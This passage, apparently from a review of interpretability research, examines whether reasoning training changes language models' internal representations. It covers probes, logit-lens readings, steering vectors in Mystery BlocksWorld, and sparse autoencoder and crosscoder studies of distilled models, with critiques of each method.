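which is proportional to the sum of the numbers. A probe on the averaged activations for Ana's problem could therefore recover 3 + 12 + 5 even if the model never added anything. Da Ros and colleagues report similar patterns when they used only the final token, which avoids this problem, but the errors in the table come from averaged activations. They also warn that probes may exploit correlations among the instances. In the scheduling problem, linear probes predicted the average duration with zero error for every model and format. That would happen if the average barely varied between instances, in which case the result says nothing about encoding.

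The table compares models from different families and developers, so the differences between Llama and gpt-oss can't be attributed to reasoning training alone. The larger gpt-oss model also activates only some of its weights for each token. In addition, the gpt-oss models reasoned before answering, which can affect results without any change to the weights. When the researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to explain its reasoning briefly before answering, its answers improved at every level of difficulty, but the same request made the 3-billion-parameter model worse.

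The knapsack columns still suggest that the models with the best answers did not encode the features in a more readable form when they first read the instance. The probe's error stays between 5.87 and 6.07 for all five models, while the error of their answers ranges from zero to 251.

### Emphasis in spoken sentences

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) make a tighter comparison in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, because they probe and question each model about the same labels. They used audiobook recordings in which software had labelled each word with one of three levels of emphasis. The language models were given only the text and had to predict the level.

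In Qwen3.8 27B, a linear probe on the best layer classified 66.7% of words correctly, compared with 48.0% for always guessing the most common level. A probe on the embedding layer, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its context, got 62.9%. So most of the gain over guessing came from the identity of the word, which is given in the prompt, and context added 3.8 points.

When the researchers asked the model directly, it got 58.6% right without examples and 62.0% with 500 examples in the prompt. Looking up each word's usual level in the training data also scored 62.0%. But the model's answers did contain some information about context, though less than its activations did. The researchers tested this with words that speakers emphasize in some sentences and not in others, measuring how well each method told the two cases apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe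 scored 0.69, the model's answers with 500 examples 0.63, and the embedding-layer probe 0.52.

The probe learned from over 100,000 labelled sentences and the model saw at most 500, so comparing their accuracy may be unfair. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that the probe is a measuring instrument whose training data do not teach the model anything. They also used the 500 sentences from their development data to recalibrate the model's answers, which raised its accuracy only to 62.3%. The comparison between the two probes is safest, since both learned from the same labels.

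Asking a model what it will do can also predict its behavior better than probing its activations. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to avoid five ingredients in recipes, then tried to predict which of the five it would leave out of a given dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, only 6.4 points better than predicting from how often the model avoided each ingredient overall. The model's own list of the ingredients it would use gave the right prediction 87.8% of the time, perhaps because listing ingredients is so similar to writing the recipe.

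### Stated and derived values inside one model

The features stated in a prompt, such as the 12 in Ana's problem, are not always the ones encoded most strongly. Merin tested four models by using probes to read digits from school word problems. A probe identified the digit perfectly at the digit's own token, but accuracy had fallen to chance three tokens later. At the last token of the prompt, where many studies apply their probes, standard probes were right 12% to 27% of the time, with chance at 10%.

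The activations still encoded the digit, however. Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, then subtracted the copies' average activations to remove everything they shared. A probe trained on the remainder identified the digit in kinds of questions it had not seen, with average accuracies of 79% to 88% in three models. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times in a loop, accuracy was 92% to 97%. The digit changed the activations consistently, but only slightly compared with the differences between questions. More training data improved standard probes, but the best one reached only 52% with 45,249 questions.

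Everything Merin varied left such a trace, including the name of a colour in an irrelevant sentence, so a probe for a computed value may only be detecting the inputs to the computation. To rule this out for a sum a + b, Merin first removed the variance that separate encodings of a and b could explain. If the model encodes the computed result, a + b should explain more of the remaining variance than a − b in addition problems and less in subtraction problems.

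In Ouro-1.4B, an intermediate value that the model never wrote narrowly passed this test just before the last digit of the answer, explaining less than 1% of the remaining variance. Swapping it for the value from another problem changed the answer in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random swap. Merin does not conclude whether the model uses the value.

In another experiment, Merin used two-step arithmetic problems that the model answered directly, and replaced the model's whole state at the five positions between the equation for the first step and the token before the answer. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of answers changed as they would if the model had carried the first result forward by itself. When Merin replaced the state at a stated number's own token, 88% to 90% of answers changed accordingly. The model depended heavily on the stated number at that position, even though the number was hard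 to read at the end of the prompt.

Other studies rank the features differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) found that in number sequences, a derived value, the difference between terms, stayed easy to decode across layers, while a number stated in the input became gradually harder to decode. But the probes for the two values used different token positions, and each had barely more training examples than weights, with no penalty to limit overfitting.

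The type of probe also affects whether a feature appears to be among the most weakly or most strongly encoded in a model. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined the results of calculation steps as a model wrote out its reasoning. The probe it calls linear performed poorly, while a logistic probe predicted the model's next result with about 92% accuracy in the deepest layers. A logistic probe is also linear in the activations, but it treats each possible value as a separate class, so the values need not lie in order along a line.

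Features closely tied to a model's output may be encoded more strongly than others. In every model tested in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes predicted what the model would say about whether a mathematics problem was solvable more accurately than they predicted what it knew.

These results support ranking features by strength only at a given token position. A stated number is encoded most strongly at its own token and weakly at later ones. A derived value can be encoded even more weakly until the model is about to write it, when it becomes much easier to decode.

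### A prediction for reasoning training

Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had already learned an easy and a hard feature. The two features predicted the new label equally well, and when both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Reasoning training also starts from existing activations, so it may draw first on features that are already prominent. Apparent gains would then be mostly in features that were easy to read from the start, such as stated quantities or a problem's overall difficulty. This is an extrapolation, because reasoning training also changes the model's own weights, while the experiment trained only the classifiers.

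Probe accuracy is a poor test of this prediction because it may already be near its ceiling, as in Nabi's study. Researchers could better test it by ranking features by their share of variance in the base model, at fixed token positions, and measuring which shares grow during training. They would also need a random network as a baseline, since a feature can be readable before any training if it is present in the input. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear classifier could read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy before training for this reason.

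If an old feature clearly gains variance during reasoning training, the training may have only strengthened existing features, or the gain could be a side effect of learning something new. In the small network, the easy feature grew stronger while the network was learning the hard one. If late-learned features tend to be weak, a new feature might explain so little variance that a researcher comparing the largest features before and after training would see only the old one growing.

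## Probes before and after reasoning training

A probe can find a feature that explains very little variance if the researcher knows what to look for. In reasoning tasks, the obvious feature to look for is the correct answer. If training improved a model's representations of the problems it reads, a probe should find the answer more easily in the trained model before it writes anything. Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

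### The answer before any text

Two of the seven models, Base and Math, are pretrained models. Math is Base after further pretraining on mathematical text. Qwen made a chat model from each, Instruct from Base and Math-Instruct from Math. The other three are reasoning models. DeepSeek made R1Distill by training Math on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. OpenR1 is a similar distillation that starts from Math-Instruct, and SimpleRL is Math after GRPO alone.

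The models were tested on four tasks. In Zebra puzzles, a list of clues determines who lives in which house. MuseD problems need chains of 3 to 25 logical deductions. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and HaluEval consists of factual questions that take little reasoning. Each task had a true/false version and a multiple-choice version, and Zebra puzzles and MuseD each came in three levels of difficulty, for a total of 16 tests.

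For Ana's problem, the true/false test would attach a candidate answer, such as 31 or 36, and the probe, a linear classifier, would use the last token's activations in the final layer to predict whether that answer is right. The researchers also train the vectors of special tokens that mark off the candidate, along with a small change to the embedding layer. They keep all later layers frozen.

Zhang and colleagues call this "nearly-linear", but the addition lets the probe adjust the input, so it can steer the frozen layers towards a computation they might not carry out on the plain prompt. A high score therefore shows that the layers can compute something about the answer when suitably prompted.

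The table shows eight of the 16 tests. The last two columns show how far the best of the other six models exceeded Base, first on the probe and then in its written answers. All figures are percentages or percentage points. Guessing would score 50% on each of these tests.

| Test | Probe, random network | Probe, Base | Best probe gain | Best gain in written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, hardest, true/false | 52.20 | 60.25 | 2.05 | 30.05 |
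| Zebra, easiest, true/false | 51.20 | 80.65 | 3.70 | 25.25 |
| MuseD, hardest, true/false | 51.72 | 92.44 | 3.56 | 19.96 |
| MuseD, easiest, true/false | 52.68 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 11.16 |
| MATH, true/false | 53.70 | 64.90 | 10.75 | 49.05 |
| MATH, two options | 51.45 | 60.95 | 12.05 | 54.25 |
| HaluEval, true/false | 52.31 | 60.02 | 2.42 | 10.81 |
| HaluEval, two options | 51.13 | 60.81 | 4.22 | 32.15 |

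In 13 of the 16 tests the best probe gain was under 5 points, and it never reached a quarter of the gain in written answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not mainly come from a better first reading of the problem. Their strongest evidence is from the hardest Zebra puzzles, where the probe on Base was right only 60% of the time. That left plenty of room to improve, yet probe accuracy rose by no more than about 2 points in any later model.

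Other tests are weaker evidence. Base already scored 100% on four MuseD tests, so no gain was possible. The comparison with written answers is also somewhat biased against the probe. On the two-option version of MATH, the best model gained 54.25 points in written answers, so Base scored at most 45.75%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model scores below chance when it often fails to give an answer in the required form. Some of the gain in written answers must therefore come from learning to answer in that form, which the probe doesn't measure.

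The best gains on MATH, 10.75 and 12.05 points, may reflect extra pretraining on mathematics. The "best gain" column takes the maximum over all six later models, of which one is Math and four descend from it (Math-Instruct and all three reasoning models). The Llama-3.1-8B family offers a cleaner comparison because its distilled and GRPO-trained versions come directly from the base model. On MATH, its best probe gains were only 4.15 and 1.85 points, while its written answers improved by 57.40 and 46.30 points.

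The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B family complicates this explanation. It also has a mathematical pretraining stage, but its MATH gains were just 4.50 and 1.90 points. It was also an exception to the pattern of small ratios. On the easiest true/false Zebra puzzles, the probe gained 5.90 points and written answers gained 12.20, a ratio of nearly a half.

How much of the probe's score comes from the model and how much from the probe's own training? Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical bound. Suppose the model carries no information about N balanced true/false labels, and the probe's trained parameters can store P bits. Then

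expected training accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) · P / N)

The bound falls below 100% only if P is less than about 0.72N, or about 14,400 bits with 20,000 training examples. The linear classifier has 7,168 weights for two classes, or about 115,000 bits at 16 bits each, before counting the trained embeddings. The bound therefore rules out nothing unless the probe uses only a small part of its nominal capacity.

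Probes on a network with random weights give more convincing evidence. On the true/false tests they barely beat guessing, so Base's advantage must come from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss an exception, the multiple-choice MuseD tests, where these probes scored up to 57.24%, against 25% for guessing, presumably because the kinds of statement in the prompt narrow down the possible conclusions.

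### How the answer becomes readable as the model writes

Zhang and colleagues gave each model the problem plus a growing part of its own chain of thought, up to 5,120 tokens, and measured at each stage how accurately a probe could read the answer. Accuracy barely changed on HaluEval. On the Zebra and MATH tests they chose, it rose as the text grew, most of all in the two distilled models, which finished with the highest accuracy. On MuseD, where the probe was nearly perfect at the start, accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell most in the strong reasoning models.

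The probe's output before the reasoning also poorly predicted whether the model would succeed. On true/false MATH problems, Zhang and colleagues used the probability that the probe gave to the correct label to predict whether R1Distill's written answer would be right. The AUC was 0.57 before the reasoning and 0.90 after it. For Instruct, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70. In both models, the probe's confidence before the reasoning was only weakly related to its confidence afterwards. *Why2Speak (2026)* reports a similar result for a model that explains its decisions. Probe outputs agreed most closely with the stated reasons after the model had written its reasoning, with no comparable agreement beforehand.

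Some of this rise in probe accuracy is unsurprising, because a model that has written "36 − 5 = 31" can copy the 31 to the position the probe reads. The rise is therefore not enough to tell whether the model's internal state has improved or the model has only written down the answer.

### Same reader, different text

To separate the effect of the text from that of the model's weights, Zhang and colleagues had Instruct read chains of thought written by Base, by itself and by R1Distill, then trained probes on its activations. In all three tasks they tried, probe accuracy varied with which model had written the text. When Instruct read R1Distill's reasoning, its probe curve looked more like R1Distill's than like its own usual curve. Probe accuracy for Base similarly improved when it read reasoning by the full DeepSeek-R1.

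The researchers also tested whether a longer context helps simply by giving the model more tokens to compute over. They replaced the reasoning with an equally long row of dots, reasoning about an unrelated decryption problem, or up to five repetitions of the question. None of these raised probe accuracy. The researchers conclude that probe accuracy depends mostly on the meaning of the text and little on differences between the models' weights.

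That conclusion applies only to how the models read reasoning. The experiment shows that Base can represent the answer about as well as R1Distill when given reasoning it didn't write. R1Distill writes better reasoning than Base because training changed its weights, but the experiment doesn't show what changed inside R1Distill to produce that improvement.

One comparison suggests that the weights alter the activations more directly. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning (2026)* measured how much activations vary while a model works on a problem. They varied more in Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off than in Qwen3-4B-Base, although the answers were only modestly longer. But each model wrote its own text, and Qwen3-4B differs from its base in more than reasoning training, so this is weak evidence against Zhang and colleagues.

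### Reinforcement learning on its own

Most of the strong reasoning models in these comparisons come from distillation. Reinforcement learning may change how a model processes a prompt even less than distillation does. Tsatsos planned to test whether probes trained before reinforcement learning still work after it, but dropped the idea because the available checkpoints were almost identical to their base models. For each prompt, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations was at least 0.9998, which is an angle of at most about one degree. For distilled models, it was between 0.79 and 0.96. Such a high cosine rules out a general reorganization but not a change in one small feature, because activations on all prompts share large components that can dominate the measure.

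Nabi found this kind of reorganization in Qwen3-0.6B. After GRPO, the direction separating mathematics problems from factual questions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the original direction, and in the last layer the two models' activations on the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of about 0.49. Probes trained separately on each model still worked almost perfectly, so the information survived but its direction changed. However, Nabi used someone else's public checkpoint as the GRPO model, and its developer may have started from different weights or trained much more aggressively than usual. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what GRPO normally does until somebody repeats it with a documented training run.

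In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked training in finer detail, following OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of RLVR to test whether it came to represent mistakes more clearly. They took school word problems that the model had solved, planted an error in an early step and let the model continue. In Ana's problem, they might change 3 × 12 to 3 × 15. They then used a probe to try to detect the error from the activations at a later number that depended on the altered step.

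For this kind of error, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout, a range no wider than its statistical uncertainty. The AUC was equally flat for two other kinds of error. As a check on the method, Bangera and Gupta trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These probes were near chance at the reasoning steps but reached an AUC of 0.93 at the final answer token, so training had changed the model's representations at the end of the solution.

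The first checkpoint dates from step 200, so a change in the first 200 steps would not be visible. Accuracy on the first attempt also rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, which left little improvement to explain. The flat curve shows that accuracy can rise slightly without clearer encoding of arithmetic errors, but it is much weaker evidence about training runs that greatly improve a model's performance.

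### Difficulty, a feature that the prompt does not state

The correct answer is a demanding target for a probe. A model might more easily estimate the problem's difficulty, which would still be useful, for example in deciding how long to work. Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes for difficulty on 60 models, using 500 problems from each of three sources. The difficulty labels are based on human performance for AMC (American school competitions) and Codeforces (competitive programming), and on language models' success rates for GSM8K (school word problems).

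At its best layer and token position, the best model reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with the AMC labels, 0.81 with Codeforces and 0.58 with GSM8K. The full results include five base models and the reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from them:

| Base model | AMC: base → distilled | Codeforces: base → distilled | GSM8K: base → distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.824 → 0.833 | 0.541 → 0.629 | 0.454 → 0.440 |
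| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.838 → 0.842 | 0.564 → 0.658 | 0.399 → 0.473 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 → 0.871 | 0.624 → 0.718 | 0.489 → 0.487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.841 → 0.851 | 0.630 → 0.705 | 0.530 → 0.531 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.855 → 0.846 | 0.592 → 0.718 | 0.499 → 0.526 |

No prompt in the study states how hard its problem is, so the model has to infer difficulty from the topic, the wording, the length or a partial attempt at a solution. Yet in the AMC column, every base model already encodes difficulty about as well as its distilled successor, with changes of about 0.01 in either direction.

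On Codeforces, by contrast, correlations rose by 0.075 to 0.126 after distillation in all five pairs. The rise could reflect stronger encoding, but instruction tuning can apparently produce the same gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 0.757, above the distilled model's 0.718, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.720. The scores also come from the best layer and position in each model, and each model used its own chat template, so formatting differences could account for part of the rise.

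#### One training run

Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a variant of GRPO on 8,890 of the harder MATH problems to track how the probes changed during reinforcement learning. They saved the model at every step and fitted new probes to each saved version. The model's accuracy on a 500-problem test set rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. The AMC probe held steady or improved, especially in the middle layers. The GSM8K probe weakened in the early and middle layers, losing up to half its correlation.

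Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are unrelated. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line to each quantity over the training steps and compared the deviations from those lines. Checkpoints with a better AMC probe than expected also had higher test accuracy than expected (p < 0.001). For the GSM8K probe, the relationship was negative (p = 0.022).

This correlation comes from one run of one small model, and memory limits kept the researchers from repeating the run with other random seeds. The correction for time is also incomplete, because test accuracy peaked well before the end and so did not follow a straight line. If the AMC probe also improved quickly and then levelled off, the two measures would deviate from their straight-line trends in similar ways for that reason alone. Neighbouring checkpoints also have almost the same weights, so the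 67 checkpoints amount to far fewer than 67 independent observations, and the p-values are too small.

Even a perfect correlation would not show what causes what. Encoding difficulty more clearly might help the model solve problems, solving problems better might make difficulty easier to encode, or the weight updates might produce both separately. A researcher could test the first possibility by removing the difficulty direction from several checkpoints and checking whether late checkpoints lose more accuracy than early ones.

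Lugoloobi and Russell pushed the pre-GRPO model's activations in the "easy" direction, which raised its accuracy on the test problems, shortened its answers and made it write more Python code. In the example they print, the unsteered model repeats a single word until it runs out of space, so the push may have helped mainly by preventing such failures. The experiment shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but not that GRPO improved the model by strengthening that direction.

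The paper attributes the difference between the two probes to the type of difficulty label, concluding that reinforcement learning amplifies the model's representation of human difficulty and overwrites its representation of model-derived difficulty. But the two types of label were also applied to different problems. The human labels are for AMC competition problems, which are much like the training data, while the model-derived labels are for easy word problems from GSM8K. The GSM8K probe may have weakened because those problems had all become easy for the model and it stopped distinguishing among them. Comparing human and model-derived labels on the same problems would settle this.

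A probe can also keep its accuracy while the components that supply the information change. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for last-layer attention heads that push activations towards "hard" or "easy". They found that heads 10 to 13 respond to easy problems in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but to hard ones in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They attribute the reversal to distillation, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the Instruct model, so mathematical pretraining or instruction tuning could have caused the difference. Their follow-up test on separate data also gives little reason to single out these heads in the Instruct model. Shifting the chosen heads towards "easy" lowered predicted difficulty by 0.135, while shifting random heads lowered it by 0.370.

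### Sums computed without written reasoning

Training a model to write out its reasoning might lead it to rely on the text and change how it computes when it doesn't write out its steps. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined this in Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI trained by reinforcement learning to produce a chain of thought. They compared it with its predecessor, Kimi K2, and with DeepSeek V3, neither of which had that training.

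One question asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Neither 74 nor 6 appears in the prompt, so the model must recall both and add them. The researchers put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. For Kimi K2.5, they also inserted an empty thinking section so that the model would answer without reasoning in words.

The researchers read the activations over the filler with a logit lens, which converts activations from an earlier layer into token probabilities the way the model does at its final layer. The lens isn't trained on labelled examples, so it cannot learn the task as a probe might. In all three models, the two numbers to be added appeared at different filler positions, and their sum appeared in late layers just before the answer. The researchers then combined the results across layers and positions. In correctly answered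 examples, the two top-ranked numbers were the ones to be added 80.6% of the time for Kimi K2.5, 74.1% for Kimi K2 and 35.2% for DeepSeek V3.

The two models without the reasoning training differ from each other far more than Kimi K2 differs from its successor, Kimi K2.5. Brauer and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does not appear to change how the models encode this computation. But the comparison covers only one kind of task, and Kimi K2.5 differs from Kimi K2 in more than its reasoning training. Most importantly, the researchers prevented Kimi K2.5 from reasoning in words, as its training had taught it to do. It may well represent sums differently when it reasons that way.

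The dots also improved Kimi K2.5's accuracy on these sums from 39% to 48%, whereas rows of dots did not improve probe performance on Qwen2.5-7B. Extra computation without meaningful text can therefore help some models on some tasks, and the negative result from Zhang and colleagues may not extend to models over a hundred times larger.

### Word meanings that form during reasoning

Besides recording intermediate results, a long chain of thought might change how the model represents the words in the problem. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, using a puzzle that gives familiar words unfamiliar meanings.

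In BlocksWorld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the rules but renames everything. "Pick up" might become "attack", and "block A is on block B" might become "A craves B". The prompt states in full what each action requires and changes, but the ordinary meaning of "attack" is a distraction.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those with the first set of new names, writing about 16,000 tokens for each renamed puzzle. Qwen2.5-32B solved 21% of the ordinary puzzles and none of these renamed puzzles. QwQ's success depended heavily on the choice of words. It solved just 5% of puzzles when the actions had gardening names such as "plant" and "harvest", which suggest a coherent but wrong story, and almost half with some sets of less connected words.

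#### Measuring the new meaning

The researchers collected the activations at each mention of an action within a short stretch of reasoning and averaged them over many puzzles. They then subtracted the average over all four actions:

vector for "attack" = average activation at "attack" − average over all four actions

The remainder is what distinguishes this action from the others. If the model has inferred the puzzle's structure, the vector for "attack" should come to resemble the vector for "illuminate" in another version of the puzzle where "illuminate" means "pick up".

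As QwQ reasoned, its vectors for matching actions grew more similar, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens, while its vectors for different actions moved apart. The vectors also came to resemble those from ordinary BlocksWorld, where actions have their usual names, such as "pick up".

Then the researchers gave QwQ's reasoning to its base model and repeated the measurements. The base model's vectors converged in much the same way but a little more slowly, perhaps because the text was unlike anything it would have written. Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test, giving DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to Qwen's Base, and got the same result.

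#### Testing whether the model uses it

To find out whether these vectors help QwQ solve puzzles, Kharlapenko and colleagues extracted them late in successful solutions and inserted them early in new ones, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At each mention of an action they replaced the activation h with

h′ = ⅔ h + ⅓ v

where v is the late vector for that action, and then rescaled h′ to the length of h. They tried vectors from the same set of names, vectors averaged over all the sets, and random vectors.

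From about layer 20 onwards, both kinds of late vector helped more than random ones. In early layers even random vectors helped, probably because they blurred the misleading everyday meaning of the words. The largest effect was with the first set of names, where accuracy rose by 10 points with vectors from the same set and by 11 with the averaged ones. Across all 14 sets, the average gains were 3.9 and 4.0 points, but these figures are inflated because they use the best of four layers for each set. Each test had 100 puzzles, so a one-point gain means one more puzzle solved.

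The averaged vectors did as well as the specific ones, which suggests that they represent the role of an action and not merely its name. Replacing the activations for actions with the matching averaged vectors also left QwQ more accurate than replacing them with the vectors for the wrong actions, which supports the same interpretation. Finally, subtracting the late vectors from QwQ's activations lowered accuracy by 2.3 or 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones, depending on the layers, with uncertainties of about one point.

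These effects are small but consistent in direction, and the comparisons with mismatched vectors show that not just any disturbance of the same kind would produce them. QwQ therefore uses the refined meanings, but they account for only a small part of its advantage over the base model, at least as far as interventions over one or two thousand tokens can show.

### Do features built during reasoning count as new?

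The vector for "attack" in its puzzle sense is new in that the model did not have it when it began to read the prompt. The model derives this meaning from the rules in the prompt, but represents it clearly only after thousands of tokens of reasoning. The representation lasts only as long as the context does.

QwQ's vectors do not meet the strict standard for new information, because the base model forms nearly the same vectors when given the same text. At most, QwQ may encode the information slightly more strongly, since its vectors converged sooner.

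The base model lacks the feature in practice because it never writes the text that would produce it. On the renamed puzzles, Qwen2.5-32B stopped after an average of 1,390 tokens, long before QwQ's vectors had settled. QwQ's writing can explain why the feature appears only when QwQ works alone, so this difference doesn't show that the feature is new.

Reasoning training may still have repurposed existing vectors. The base model forms them when it reads QwQ's reasoning, but it may not use them to choose its next move. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to steer the base model in the same way and saw no noticeable improvement, but this was because the model broke down over such long contexts, so we can't tell from this result whether it could have used the vectors.

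Something in the trained weights must also make QwQ keep going, try an action, detect a conflict and start again. The probes in all these studies tested for the correct answer, a planted error, a problem's difficulty, a sum or the role of an action, so none would have detected a feature that controls when to check a step. Finding such a feature requires a method that does not depend on choosing it in advance.

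## Feature dictionaries of distilled reasoning models

A feature dictionary can reveal features nobody thought to look for. Researchers train a second network to break a model's activations into recurring parts, then read the texts that activate each part to work out what it represents. The method could find a feature for "now check the result" even if nobody had labelled any examples of checking. Most of the dictionary studies here use models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and several report features that the base models appear to lack.

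### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one activation vector x at a time. Its encoder computes a score for every entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

ReLU turns negative scores into zero, and training leaves only a few entries with a positive score at any token. The decoder rebuilds the vector from these active entries. Each entry i has its own direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their scores:

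x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, adds up the lengths that the active entries contribute, which favours short lists of active entries. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 entries on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers. On average, 85 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

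As a side effect, the penalty shrinks every contribution and removes small ones. Suppose an entry should contribute a length c and does not overlap with the others. The length s that minimizes (c − s)² + λs is c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 shrinks to 0.8 and one of 0.15 becomes zero. A dictionary can therefore miss a feature that is present in the model's activations.

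### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models at once. Both models read the same text, and at each token the crosscoder combines the base model's activations x_A and the reasoning model's activations x_B into a single list of scores:

f = ReLU(W_A · x_A + W_B · x_B + b)

It then reconstructs each model's activations from these scores, using a separate decoder for each model. Every entry therefore has two directions, d_A and d_B. If only the reasoning model needs an entry, d_A should shrink towards zero. Researchers sort entries by their relative decoder norm:

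relative norm = ‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 0 marks an entry as specific to the base model, 0.5 as shared by both models, and near 1 as specific to the reasoning model. Each entry has a single score for both models, so the crosscoder does not show which model made the entry active.

### Self-reflection features in distilled Qwen models

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each paired with a base model. Each dictionary had 32,768 entries and covered a middle layer. Half of the 400 million training tokens came from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and half from general text.

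The two models shared most dictionary entries. The 100 entries most specific to the distilled model included some for self-reflection and some for verifying calculations. The self-reflection entries were active on text expressing doubt about what the model had just written. Steering with one entry made the distilled model reason at extreme length about 5 − 1. Steering with another made it reach its conclusions sooner.

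Some of the entries most specific to the base model were also active on reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark believe these entries only recognize the word "wait", partly because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more often.

They also ablated entries that were often active on words such as "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively" and had a relative norm above 0.5, setting their activations to zero. The distilled model's scores for those words dropped sharply, while the base model's barely changed. But entries above 0.5 have longer vectors in the distilled model, so removing them takes more out of that model by construction. The result shows that the distilled model uses these entries, but it is weak evidence that the base model does not.

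### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They collected passages of the distilled model's reasoning that stopped just before a "wait". For each entry in the crosscoder's dictionary, they estimated how much removing the entry would lower the probability of "wait", by multiplying the entry's score by the slope of that probability along the entry's direction. They then studied the 50 entries that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

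The base and reasoning models shared many of the entries in both the promoting and suppressing groups. No promoting entry was found only in the base model, and the suppressing group had more entries found only in the reasoning model than the promoting group did. Distillation may therefore have affected when the model moves on as much as when it hesitates.

The researchers steered with all 100 entries on one problem, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. Strong steering with the promoting entries often made the model just repeat "wait". The suppressing entries had more varied effects. Depending on the entry, the model restarted from its first approach, turned to something it had supposedly read, or finished its answer.

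The model normally solved 81 of 100 competition problems. Steering with three entries that suppress "wait" left accuracy between 79% and 84% but lengthened the typical answer by 21% to 39%. Steering with an entry that promotes "wait" lengthened it by 45% and cut accuracy to 61%. Suppressing "wait" therefore does not necessarily shorten the reasoning, nor does more hesitation necessarily improve accuracy.

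### When a shared feature looks new

Both crosscoder studies used an L1 penalty, which can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to only one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

Complete shrinkage is one way that a feature training merely strengthened can appear to be new. Suppose a feature contributes a length of 1 in the reasoning model and 0.15 in the base model. With λ = 0.4, the penalty reduces these to 0.8 and 0, so the relative norm becomes 1, as it would for a new feature.

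The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a base-only entry and a reasoning-only entry. A shared entry with score f adds f(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖) to the penalty. The two separate entries add f‖d_A‖ + f‖d_B‖, which is the same amount, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. In a crosscoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only entries with almost identical directions. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. An old feature that the trained model uses in new contexts can therefore appear to be new.

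Both problems can be detected by finding the multiple β of a supposedly new entry's contribution that best fits each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's β to the trained model's β should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. In the Gemma crosscoder, 2,132 of 3,176 chat-only entries had a ratio above 0.6, so 67% were falsely classed as chat-only.

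The result was more extreme for a pair of reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version that Nvidia had trained further by reinforcement learning. The crosscoder labelled 59 entries as specific to the further-trained model, and 58 of those labels were false. The two models differ by reinforcement learning done after distillation, so the 98% error rate does not apply to distillation itself.

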